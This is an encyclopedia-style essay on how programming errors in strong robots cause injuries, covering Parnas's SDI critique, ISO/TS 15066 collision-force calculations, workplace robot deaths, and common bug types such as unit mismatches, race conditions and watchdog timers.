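# Software Errors in Strong Robots: Reliability, Safety and Responsibility

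## Why errors in robot software are a moral concern

A robot is a powered machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and acts on it. Examples include welding arms in car factories, driverless cars, warehouse vehicles, some weapons and human-shaped robots. Many of these machines can move faster or push harder than the people near them, and software controls nearly every movement they make. Programmers make mistakes in that software, and testers miss some of them. A mistake that would freeze a laptop can swing a robot's steel arm into somebody. Engineers study these errors as problems of reliability and safety. Philosophers study them too, because some people choose to build these machines and put them among others who often had no say in the decision.

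### The first-generation problem

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, contains an early statement of the moral concern. It discusses robots that might one day fight with little human control, and one difficulty it describes is the "first-generation problem". Every new technology has errors, which its makers usually correct in the next version. In an internet product, these errors are little more than a nuisance, because users complain and the company releases a patch. The makers of an armed robot cannot rely on correcting errors after release, because an error may be discovered only when the robot kills someone.

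In October 2007, a single malfunction in a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army killed nine of the army's own soldiers and wounded 14. Lin and colleagues, who cited the case soon afterwards, thought it naive to expect that nothing similar would happen again. Such a malfunction can start in a mechanical part as well as in code, but the origin hardly matters for their argument.

They agree that rigorously testing the robot before deployment is the morally correct course, but they doubt that testing can ever find every error. Manufacturers already test their robots, yet certifying one as free of errors remains difficult if not impossible, for two reasons. First, test conditions differ from real ones. A battlefield is less orderly than any test site, and nobody can list in advance everything that might happen on it. Second, the robot's program may run to millions of lines, far too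 many to test in every possible use. Ordinary software supports their view, since customers keep finding new errors in products that were tested before release.

Even a short program can fail if its robot works in a public street, where conditions differ from those in the tests. A long program is hard to check even if it only runs a factory arm behind a fence, where almost nothing unforeseen happens. A humanoid robot in a kitchen has both problems. These two reasons show only that nobody can guarantee the absence of errors, not that any given robot contains an error that will hurt someone. A demand for perfection would also fit poorly with the rest of the report, in which Lin and colleagues ask only that a military robot follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. They recommend long testing and gradual release, which they call a moral minimum.

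The concern soon extended beyond battlefield robots. In *Robot Ethics*, Lin previewed a 2011 survey by the same three authors that covers all kinds of robots and divides the ethical issues into safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact. Programming mistakes had been one item in a list of technical challenges in 2008, but the survey includes errors in the name of one of its three branches.

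### Parnas and the missile shield

Computer scientists had argued over much the same point two decades earlier. In 1983 President Reagan called for a shield against nuclear missiles, which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from the panel that advised on SDI's computing, objecting that nobody could ever have grounds to trust its software. The eight essays he sent with his resignation were published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Parnas did not object to weapons work itself, and had spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft.

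Part of his case applies to all software. An engineer who designs an amplifier works with continuous functions, in which a small change in input always produces a small change in output, so the amplifier won't behave unexpectedly between two closely spaced test inputs. A program moves among separate states, and changing one number by one unit can send it down a different branch. Early digital devices also had separate states, but few enough that engineers could test them all. A computer chip has a great many, but it consists largely of repeated small circuits, each simple enough to test exhaustively. Software also has an enormous number of states but lacks this repetition, so engineers can't test it in the same way.

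Three sensor readings of 32 bits each can combine in 2^96 ways, or about 8 × 10^28. A computer that tried a billion combinations a second would need about 2.5 trillion years to try them all. Parnas thought software would always differ from older kinds of engineering in this way.

The rest of his case concerned missile defence. The programmers would have to rely on assumptions about warheads and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. They could not know which of the system's own computers and sensors would survive the attack, or how much computing it would require, although every calculation had a deadline. Many of the weapons and sensors would carry large programs of their own, which could be changed separately. Nobody could test the system realistically beforehand, and the war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never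 Trust the SDI Software*, reduced these objections to one: nobody could ever verify through actual use that the software was correct.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, objected in his notes *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science makes even the most complex program impossible to verify. He was right in principle. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of at most a few hundred lines, and engineers have since proved much longer programs correct. But a proof compares a program with its specification, the statement of what the program is supposed to do, and Parnas also argued that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle nobody had seen.

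Much of this also applies to a robot that works among people. Its designers cannot list everything it will meet, its calculations have deadlines, and different teams keep altering its parts. But a robot, unlike the system Parnas discussed, can be rehearsed. A company can try out a humanoid in real kitchens, or a driverless car on real roads, for years, and can send corrections to a whole fleet. Parnas held that software becomes reliable only through such corrections, made in the field. However, the use that would make a robot trustworthy also exposes people to its mistakes, so his argument about engineering also leads to the first-generation problem.

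### The control loop

A robot's software acts on the world through a control loop in which it reads the sensors, computes a command, drives the motors and starts over, often hundreds of times a second. Lin and colleagues described how most systems of 2008 divided this work into three layers. The lowest, reflexive layer turns sensor readings into reactions almost instantly. The supervisory layer above it oversees the reflexes and translates instructions from the top layer into a form they can execute. The top, deliberative layer plans, learns, tracks the robot's location and manages its interactions with people.

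The three-tier arrangement is still used in Helix 02, a control system that the American company Figure announced for its humanoids in January 2026. According to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*, the lowest tier handles balance and contact forces 1,000 times a second, and the middle one turns goals into whole-body movements 200 times a second. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to something unexpected, and in that time the lowest tier runs about 250 cycles. An error there therefore takes effect long before a bystander can step back. A planning error takes longer to appear, but the lower tiers may carry out a bad plan flawlessly.

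The layers are now built differently. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the lowest layer replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code with a learned controller, a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that the controller has 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Figure published no error rates for it. An engineer can check whether a line of code is right, but can't check the parameters this way because none of them is right or wrong by itself. The objection from length therefore still applies, and is probably harder to answer. Parnas already distrusted the artificial intelligence of his own day, which consisted of rules that researchers accumulated by trial and error, because one could never know when such a program would fail.

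### Errors, failures and safety

A programming error is a mistake that someone wrote into a program and that stays unseen until some input triggers it. It is one kind of design fault, which is any mistake in what people specified or built, as opposed to a part that wears out or breaks. A failure happens when the system visibly does something other than what it should.

Reliability and safety are also easy to confuse. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification says, for a given time and in given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that neither guarantees the other. Her example of an unsafe system with reliable parts is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they gave off a spurious signal, which was normal for such legs. The programmers had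 been told that a signal from the legs meant touchdown, so the program shut down the engines and the craft fell. The legs and the program both met their specifications, but nobody had specified how the two should work together. Conversely, a bolted-down factory arm with an oversensitive sensor that halts it ten times a shift would be unreliable but would hurt no one.

The lander's error is more typical than a typing mistake would be. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a study of fatal accidents in which coding errors made up only 3 percent of the failures that came from software developers' mistakes. Even a perfect search for mistakes in the code would have missed most of those failures. The largest class of problems arose earlier, when people worked out what the program should do.

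Software also fails differently from machinery. A bearing wears, and a mechanic can often hear it failing. Running a program rarely changes it, as the committee observed, and its failures come suddenly and leave no broken part, such as a cracked spar, for investigators to examine. Given the same inputs, state and timing, a program behaves the same way however long it has been in use. Its failures look random because the inputs that expose an error, such as an unusual order of events or low-angle sunlight on a camera, occur irregularly.

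In September 2004 the air traffic control centre at Palmdale, California, lost all voice contact with the aircraft it was handling. The outage disrupted about 800 flights, and at least five times aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. The system had shut down because a countdown timer in its software reached zero. The controllers had no warning, although anyone who knew about the timer could have predicted when this would happen. The Federal Aviation Administration knew about the problem and had ordered a restart every 30 days until a correction arrived, but staff had not followed the order.

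An error in a program is present in every copy from the day of release, whereas mechanical parts such as bearings wear out one at a time. In 2005, Toyota identified a software flaw that made Prius cars stall or shut down at high speed. The flaw affected 23,900 vehicles.

A single software error can now be present in thousands of identical humanoid robots at once. China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to produce over 100,000 in the full year, according to an industry ministry official cited by Global Times (2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) summarises an industry report that puts the country's share of world shipments at 97 percent and describes a move from small trials to routine work. An industry body has an interest in that description, and robots that have left the factory are not necessarily working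 near people.

### From error to moral claim

The argument for moral concern is that complex software always contains errors, errors make a robot's behaviour unpredictable, and unpredictable behaviour is dangerous in a strong robot. Building such a robot and releasing it among people is therefore a moral act, and whoever does it owes those people a justification.

There is good evidence that even the most carefully engineered software contains errors. The National Research Council's committee cites an analysis of aircraft programs that had been certified at the two strictest levels of the aviation standard and still had many serious, safety-related defects. Yet the committee also credits aircraft software with an excellent record and remarkably few failures, so a program can contain serious errors and still operate safely for years. The committee was unsure how much the standard's procedures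 contributed to this record, and suggested that developers who know that lives depend on their work become more cautious and more willing to hear criticism.

A software error does not always make behaviour unpredictable. The Palmdale timer, for example, ran out exactly on schedule. Strength matters a great deal, but a powerful arm that moves erratically can still harm no one if it is behind a fence or if a separate device cuts its power in time.

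A real chance of harm to people who did not choose to take the risk is enough to make errors in robot software a moral concern. But this does not settle whether to release the robot, and the committee found specialists divided over the same question about software in general. Some would hold back any critical system that lacks evidence of its dependability. Others would accept some risk of catastrophe because such systems could save lives. Withholding a machine that would have prevented injuries is also a moral act, although the committee thought it less likely to lead to a claim for damages than releasing one that causes injuries.

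## How strong robots injure people, and how often they have

Most people killed by robots at work died from contact with a moving machine. The harm from such contact depends largely on whether the person can move away. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) distinguishes two kinds of contact in its rules for robots that share a workspace with people. In a blow, or transient contact, the robot hits a body part that is free to recoil. In a clamp, or quasi-static contact, the robot presses the body part against something else, such as a wall, a table or another part of the machine.

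A blow usually ends within a fraction of a second. The body part moves away and takes some of the robot's energy with it, so the tissue at the point of contact absorbs only the rest. A clamped body part can't move away, so its tissue has to absorb nearly all of the energy, and the motors may keep pushing. If the robot has no spring or clutch that yields and no sensor that detects the contact, the force rises until the arm reaches its programmed position or the motors can push no harder. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots likens a blow to a bump or knock and says people can take a great deal of force from one. A clamp is not always worse, since a fast blow to the head can kill and a weak gripper can hold a hand without hurting it.

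### The collision model

In 2016 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with a method for calculating how fast a robot may move before a collision becomes painful. The method models the collision as two masses, the robot and the body part, connected by a spring that represents the soft tissue. The robot's mass in this model is its effective mass, the mass that a moving part brings to a collision, which depends on the robot's build and posture.

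Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the formula step by step. A robot of effective mass mR moves at speed v towards a body part of mass mH that is at rest. On contact the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed. At that moment the tissue is at its most compressed and the force reaches its peak. Conservation of momentum fixes the common speed at v × mR / (mR + mH). The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had alone, and the difference is ½ × m × v², where

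m = 1 / (1/mH + 1/mR).

The missing energy has gone into the tissue. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with a force F stores an energy of F² / 2k, so setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

F = v × √(k × m).

Doubling the speed therefore doubles the peak force, while doubling the stiffness or the combined mass m raises it by about 40 percent. The peak is the same whether the robot bounces off afterwards or keeps moving with the body.

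*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the ISO/TS 15066 values for each part of the body. The chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, the combined mass m is 8 kg. At 1 metre per second, which is slower than walking pace, the peak force is √(25,000 × 8), or about 447 newtons. That is roughly the weight of a 45 kg object, and it would push the chest in by about 18 millimetres.

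The specification permits a force of 140 newtons on the chest in a clamp and 280 newtons in a blow, which it assumes lasts less than half a second. A blow at 1 metre per second would exert 447 newtons, so the robot would have to slow to 280/447, or about 0.63 metres per second. In a clamp the body part can't recoil, so Zanella and colleagues treat it as infinitely heavy. The combined mass then equals the robot's own 10 kg, the force at 1 metre per second rises to 500 newtons, and the permitted speed falls to 140/500, or 0.28 metres per second.

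The same calculation gives these speeds for other parts of the body, again for a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg. The limit does not double for a blow to the face.

| Body part | Effective mass (kg) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Clamp limit (N) | Blow limit (N) | Permitted speed, blow (m/s) | Permitted speed, clamp (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 4.4 | 75 | 65 | 65 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Chest | 40 | 25 | 140 | 280 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
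| Abdomen | 40 | 10 | 110 | 220 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Hand and fingers | 0.6 | 75 | 140 | 280 | 1.36 | 0.16 |
| Lower leg | 75 | 60 | 130 | 260 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The difference is largest for the hand. A free hand is so light that the robot knocks it aside, but a hand lying on a workbench cannot move away, so the permitted speed drops to about an eighth of that for a free hand. ISO/TS 15066 makes only part of this correction. It lowers the force limit for clamping but keeps the body part's ordinary mass, as if the hand could still recoil. Calculated that way, the permitted speed for a trapped hand is 0.68 metres per second, about four times the speed in the table. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the specification may underestimate the danger of clamping, especially for the neck, hands and arms.

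The difference also grows with the robot's weight. If the effective mass is 100 kg instead of 10, the model gives about 850 newtons for a blow to the chest at 1 metre per second, and about 1,600 for a clamp. A free body limits the force of a blow however heavy the robot is, because it moves away once the robot has pushed it up to speed, but a clamp has no such limit. Real tissue stiffens as it compresses, so the model is only a rough guide to forces this large.

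The effective mass is uncertain. The specification estimates it as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus its whole load. This estimate is usually too high, which makes the robot slower than necessary. But the true value changes with the robot's posture and the direction of the collision, and in some postures it exceeds the estimate, making the calculated speed too high.

Zanella and colleagues also considered a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, whose controller could not determine which part of the body it might hit or whether the person could move away. The robot would always have to stay within the speed limit for a clamped face, about 0.10 metres per second. It could move more than ten times faster if the controller had reliable information that the robot could hit only the person's arm or torso and that the person was free to recoil. A manufacturer therefore has a strong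 commercial reason to add cameras and software that recognise people, although a recognition error could then let the robot move too fast.

### Where the limits come from

The force limits mark the point at which contact begins to hurt. They draw heavily on an experiment at the University of Mainz for DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the researchers held each volunteer still and pressed a plunger with rounded edges, 14 millimetres square, against 29 points on the body. They increased the force slowly, by 2 to 5 newtons a second, until the volunteer pressed a button to signal that it had become painful. About 100 volunteers provided roughly 9,000 usable measurements.

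Pain normally starts before injury does, so the limits leave a healthy adult some margin. The 447-newton blow to the chest in the example would exceed the limit and probably hurt, but it might not break a rib. The limits for blows are less well supported than those for clamping, because the Mainz plunger applied only slow pressure and the specification doubles the result based on other research. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that researchers have since measured the effects of impacts directly, and that the standards committees will consider the results in the next revision.

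The volunteers were not typical of the people who might encounter a robot outside a factory. DGUV describes them as 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. A later impact experiment, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, tested 37 adults aged 19 to 32. The bibliography of ISO's specification lists a 1988 report on the build of male military aviators. These choices are defensible for a workplace, where nearly everyone near the robot is an adult of working age, but they provide no measurements for children or frail old people.

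Scaling down the adult figures is not a safe way to fill the gap for children. A robot arm that passes at the height of an adult's waist may be level with a five-year-old's face, where even the adult limit for a blow is 65 newtons, compared with 220 at the waist. In the model, a child's lower mass reduces the peak force of a blow, but the child is also pushed away faster. If a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg hits a 40 kg chest at 1 metre per second, the chest is moving at 0.2 metres per second by the time of peak force. A 10 kg chest would reach 0.5 metres per second, and the child would be more likely to fall and hit something else.

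In 2025 ISO added most of this material to ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 edition. Part 2, which covers installation, now contains the distinction between blows and clamps, the limits for each part of the body and a method for measuring contact forces. It also has formulas for the distance a robot must keep from a person to be able to stop before touching them. Installers of robots that may touch people must now measure the forces and pressures, which the 2011 edition did not require. The table of limits is formally guidance, though the binding text refers to it, and Zanella and colleagues report that its values are the same as in 2016.

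The new edition also applies the term "collaborative", meaning fit to work beside people, only to a particular use of a robot, and no longer to the robot itself. To illustrate why, Control Design cites Nelson Shea, who asks whether a weak robot is acceptable if its job is to handle a knife. The standard limits pressure as well as force because a narrow edge concentrates the same force on a smaller area.

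These rules apply only to factory robots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 1 of the new standard expressly excludes consumer robots for the home, service robots that deal with the public, and medical and military machines. A manufacturer may still apply the limits to a humanoid in a kitchen or a shopping centre, but this standard does not require it. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

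### Limits in hardware and limits in software

Some robots physically can't exceed a force limit. A small motor can push only so hard, a mechanical clutch slips when the load passes its setting, and a spring in a joint gives way. A programming error can't strengthen the motor or tighten the clutch. Many industrial arms, however, have motors far stronger than the pain limits allow and rely on software to limit their force. The software may cap the arm's speed or stop it when a sensor registers too much force. If the software contains an error, or someone enters a wrong setting, a person in front of the robot may be exposed to its full strength.

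According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard requires installers to verify those settings and protect them with checksums, which are numbers computed from the settings to reveal unintended changes. A checksum can reveal that somebody changed a limit after approval, but not that the approved limit was wrong.

Software can also be used to justify letting a robot move faster. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that makes an arm respond to an outside push as if it were lighter than it is. They enter this lower effective mass into the ISO formula, which then permits a higher speed. In simulations, the arm worked faster while remaining within the specification. But its actual mass is unchanged, so if the controller fails, the arm is already moving faster than the formula would allow for its actual mass.

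Hardware limits have gaps too. A weak motor protects well against clamping but not necessarily against a blow, because it can still accelerate the arm to a high speed over a distance. Suppose a motor pushes an arm that has an effective mass of 10 kg with only 50 newtons, far below the clamp limit for the chest. After half a metre of free movement, the arm reaches about 2.2 metres per second, and by the ISO formula it would hit a chest with a force of about 1,000 newtons. The designer also has to limit the speed or the distance, or make the arm much lighter.

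Weak motors also limit what the robot can do. Lifting a 20 kg box takes about 196 newtons, which is more than the specification allows when a robot clamps a person's chest. Counterweights or springs can carry part of a load, but a general-purpose humanoid that lifts heavy things will usually be strong enough to hurt someone, and its software then has to prevent injuries. Independent figures on how hard such machines hit are scarce. In 2025, a former safety engineer filed a lawsuit over the strength of Figure's humanoids.

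### Deaths at work

The first robot-related death in the United States occurred at a car plant in 1979. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, recounts that a robotic arm used for retrieving parts struck a worker and kept working. Half an hour passed before anyone found the body. Layne mentions no programming error, but the robot evidently could not detect that it had hit someone.

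In July 1981 a robot killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan. He had entered a fenced area to work on the robot without shutting it down completely, and its arm pushed him against another machine. The usual accounts attribute his death to the entry and the incomplete shutdown, not to the robot's program.

In July 1984, a worker died after entering the enclosure of a die-casting robot without cutting its power. It was the first robot-related death that US government researchers investigated. *Occupational Fatality* (1985), a report by the US Centers for Disease Control, describes a "pinch point" between the moving back of the robot and a fixed pole. Neither the operator nor the other workers seemed to have recognised that the pole was dangerous. The investigators also thought the barrier around the robot was probably better at preventing accidental than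 deliberate entry. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) calls this the first publicly documented case in the country, although the 1979 death preceded it.

Layne describes later deaths that follow a similar pattern. In one, somebody accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the worker. In another, an injection-moulding machine began its automatic cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. In the third, a driverless forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. All three machines still had power, and each may have been moving exactly as programmed when it killed the person in its way.

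Layne searched the US census of fatal work injuries from 1992 to 2017 for words such as "robot" and "driverless", checked the results by hand and found 41 deaths. In 32 of them (78 percent), the robot touched the victim while moving under its own power. The census coded 25 deaths as people caught in or compressed by equipment and five as people struck by it. Some of those 25 people may have been struck first, but the proportions suggest that clamping was the main cause of death.

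Twenty-four of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The records describe the work in 17 of these, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Such tasks bring people within reach of a machine that may start again as soon as they have fixed it. The records mention a robot cell, cage or light curtain in only about a quarter of the 41 deaths, but many descriptions were short and may have left the enclosure out, so more of the victims may have been inside a guarded area. The maintenance figure is better evidence that people often died where the normal safeguards no longer separated them from the robot.

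Layne gives no figure for deaths due to software, but that does not mean there were none. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), explains that injury records have no standard code for robots and lack details of how an incident happened. If a worker is crushed in a robot cell, an investigator can establish that the power was on, but may never learn whether the arm moved on a correct command or a faulty one.

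The total depends on what counts as a robot. EHS Today reports an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne found over a slightly longer period. By either count, robots have caused few of the deaths at American workplaces. Layne counted seven to nine deaths in each period of five or six years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. These figures are consistent with a falling risk per robot, but they can't establish it because they compare American deaths with worldwide installations.

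### Surgery, weapons and a park in Xinjiang

Surgical robots have a larger record of incidents, partly because US manufacturers must report certain problems to the Food and Drug Administration. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman, Leveson and colleagues, 2016) examined 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013. These included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries to patients, though a report of a death does not establish that the robot caused it. Broken or burnt pieces of instruments that fell into the patient accounted for 14.7 percent of the reports, unintended movements of instruments for 8.6 percent, and system errors for 5 percent. Worn cables and faulty sensors can also cause unintended movements and system errors, so those two figures do not count programming errors alone. Surgical robots are only loosely comparable to factory robots, because a surgeon steers them and they are meant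 to cut the patient.

The cause of the cannon malfunction that killed nine South African soldiers in 2007 is still disputed. The army at first assumed the problem was mechanical, while press reports raised the possibility of a computer error. The case is therefore poor evidence about how often software errors kill people.

A video that spread around the world in June 2026 shows a humanoid robot kicking a small boy during its martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-western China. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) describes how the robot throws a few punches, turns and kicks the boy, who clutches his chest and doubles over. The robot then takes a few steps back and stands still. Chinese state media reported that the park paused the show and that the child was not seriously hurt.

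Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, cites Chinese media identifying the robot as a Unitree G1 and writes that the boy had leaned in close during a spinning kick. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, reports that the parents said staff were operating the robot and that it was not acting autonomously. Lim describes such shows as sequences of programmed moves. Both accounts can be right, since an operator may start a routine that the robot then performs alone. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended".

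If they are right, the robot reliably carried out its specification, which included a kick with a crowd within reach, so the kick was not a failure in the engineering sense. The fault then lies with whoever planned the show without a barrier, or with an operator who did not stop the robot in time. Lim mentions that another G1 injured a child in March when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi Province, but gives no cause.

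The case also shows that limits set for adults are a poor guide to the risk to a child. Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons, less than half of what ISO/TS 15066 allows for a blow to an adult's abdomen, but adds that experts consider such a kick capable of causing a young child severe pain and perhaps internal injuries. The 100-newton figure may be too low. The ISO formula gives about 410 newtons for a foot with an effective mass of 2 kg that hits an adult's abdomen at 3 metres per second. Nobody has published a measurement of the actual kick.

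### Why the record may not predict robots without fences

Nearly all of the evidence on deaths comes from stationary robots, which were involved in 34 of Layne's 41 cases. The people near them were employees, whom an employer can train and keep at a distance. A humanoid in a home or shop moves among untrained people, some of them children, who may be within its reach for hours a day. If it falls, it can also hit someone with much of its weight. John Howard, then the director of NIOSH, said in EHS Today that the risks of robots working alongside people were "not yet well understood".

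Many robots that work without fences are lighter and slower than a car factory's welding arms, so a typical collision should do less harm. They may also need fewer of the hurried repairs inside a cage that have killed many workers. Deaths could stay rare while bruises and broken fingers become common, and a census of fatal injuries would not show the increase.

The old accident record contains almost nothing about software errors, because a fence protects people from an error without correcting it. When a fenced arm swings the wrong way, it may ruin a workpiece or dent the cage, and the maintenance department deals with it. The error can appear in the death statistics only if someone is inside the fence. Without the fence, the same error can injure anyone within reach.

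## How an error in code becomes a dangerous movement

A mistake in a robot's program can cause harm only once it affects a motor. In a simple arm, the program reads the angle of a joint from a sensor, subtracts it from the angle the joint should have, and commands a speed proportional to the difference. A motor drive, an electronic unit with a small program of its own, supplies the current the motor needs to reach that speed. The current produces torque, or turning force. If a person's body holds the joint back, the drive raises the current, so the force clamping the person can keep rising.

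If a programmer subtracts the two angles in the wrong order, the arm moves away from its target. Every later step in the loop works correctly, so the wider gap produces a faster command, which widens the gap further. If the program commands 5 millimetres per second for every millimetre of error at the hand, the gap after t seconds is its starting size multiplied by e^(5t). A gap of 1 millimetre grows to about 15 centimetres in one second. After 1.2 seconds it is 40 centimetres, and the hand is moving at 2 metres per second.

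An error as crude as this would show the first time anyone switched the arm on. Errors that survive into released software usually appear only under some special condition. Programmers can also stop a wrong value before it reaches the motor by checking it against a limit, but they sometimes get the limits wrong too. PX4, a free autopilot program for drones, has 1,306 such limits, according to Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. In one case the developers had forgotten to check the speed command after calculating it, and a drone flew away. In another they had let a control value range from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, which permitted negative thrust, and negative thrust makes a fixed-wing drone crash.

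### The main kinds of error

Many of the best examples come from *ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 221 errors from seven pieces of software for the Robot Operating System (ROS). ROS is a free framework in which a robot's software consists of many small programs that send each other messages. One program might read the camera, another plan a path and another drive the wheels.

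The numbers in those messages usually carry no units. A joint that should turn at 30 degrees per second needs the command 0.52 if its drive works in radians per second. If the programmer sends 30, the command is for nearly five turns per second, 57 times too fast, and the arm speeds up until it reaches a limit or its motor's maximum speed. Coordinates have a similar weakness, because the same three numbers describe different places depending on whether they were measured from the robot's base or its gripper.

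ROBUST contains 20 errors that gave a robot a false model of itself or its surroundings, some because of wrong units or missing conversions. In one, a camera driver delivered mirror images to a program written for normal ones. In another, a misnamed setting made a robot report its position (x, y, z) as (x, x, x). *RoboDx* (2026), a test of how well AI systems diagnose and repair robot software, cites tools that help programmers detect mismatched units and wrong reference frames.

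A sign error in the code can be hard to spot from the operator's screen. Timperley and colleagues give the example of a program that receives a speed command, correctly updates its estimate of the robot's position, and then reverses the sign of the command it sends to the wheels. The screen shows a left turn while the robot turns right.

Two programs that run at the same time can interfere with each other if they share data. Suppose one program is replacing the coordinates of a target while another reads them. The second program may pick up the new x with the old y and z, and send the arm towards a point that nobody chose. This happens only if the read falls in the tiny interval between two writes, so the same test can succeed thousands of times before it fails. Programmers call this a race condition, and they normally prevent it by locking the data until all three coordinates are written.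 Twenty of the errors in ROBUST involved shared resources or timing, most commonly because the programmer had left out such coordination.

Old sensor data can mislead a robot even if the readings were accurate when taken. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.7 metres in half a second, so a robot that relies on a position half a second old will steer around a place the person has already left. A time stamp on each message lets the receiving program discard old readings. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that calculated its path only once, at the start of a task. When new obstacles appeared, it hesitated and backed away for a long time instead of going round them. The fault made that robot useless rather than dangerous, but a heavier or faster one working from an old map could run into somebody.

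Computers store each number in a fixed space, and a value too large for that space can overflow. A signed 16-bit number goes up to 32,767. In many systems, adding one more turns it into −32,768, so a motor command for full speed forward becomes one for full speed in reverse. A related error affected Kobuki, a small wheeled base. According to Timperley and colleagues, its program lost precision when it converted a decimal number into a short whole number during a repeated calculation, and in special cases the robot drove in the opposite direction.

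People can also be wrong about what a robot is ready to do. Aviation specialists call it mode confusion when a crew is mistaken about which mode an autopilot is in. Ladkin (2009), in *Securing the Interface*, applies the idea to robots that share a room with people. He retells a second-hand story in which an android in the corner of a meeting room suddenly began to move rapidly because a researcher elsewhere was loading new software into it, unaware that the robot was executing it immediately.

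A drone error had a similar effect. ArduPilot, another free autopilot, had been installed in more than a million vehicles by 2018. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, found that one of ArduPilot's programmers had left out the word "break", which ends one branch of a program. As a result, a command to open the parachute also ran the next branch, a motor test. If the operator had disarmed the drone, which should have kept its motors from turning, the command armed it again and spun one of them. This could have injured a mechanic who was working near the propeller because the drone was disarmed.

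### When the program crashes

A crash can be dangerous even though a stopped program can't send any more wrong commands, because the robot may keep moving. Chen and colleagues cite a robot whose control program crashed when the user tried to cancel a task. The robot kept moving even after it hit an obstacle.

What a robot does after its software crashes depends largely on its motor drives. Some keep carrying out the last command they received, which helps when a single message is late but is dangerous when the commands have stopped altogether. Others cut the current when commands stop, so unless a brake engages, a raised arm sinks under its own weight and a standing humanoid collapses.

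Designers can add a watchdog timer, a clock that the control program has to reset at short intervals. If the program crashes or freezes, the resets stop, the clock runs out and a separate circuit brakes the motors. The robot still travels some distance first. Take an arm whose hand is moving at 2 metres per second, with a watchdog set to 0.1 seconds and brakes that slow it by 10 metres per second every second:

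- before the watchdog runs out, the hand travels 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres;
- while braking, it travels v²/2a = 2²/(2 × 10) = 0.2 metres.

The hand therefore stops 0.3 seconds after the crash, having moved 0.4 metres. By the time a bystander could react, it has only about a centimetre left to travel.

This calculation assumes that the arm was moving steadily. If the program crashed while the arm was accelerating at 10 metres per second every second, and the drive held the same torque, the hand would reach 3 metres per second before the watchdog ran out and would travel about 0.7 metres in total. Halving the arm's speed shortens the stopping distance more than halving the watchdog's time. At a steady 2 metres per second, halving the watchdog's time to 0.05 seconds cuts the distance from 0.4 to 0.3 metres. Halving the speed instead cuts it to 0.15 metres, because braking distance grows with the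 square of the speed. A very short watchdog time also stops the robot whenever a working program runs slightly late.

More importantly, a watchdog detects only missed timer resets. The program with the reversed subtraction would still reset its timer on time while the arm accelerated away from its target.

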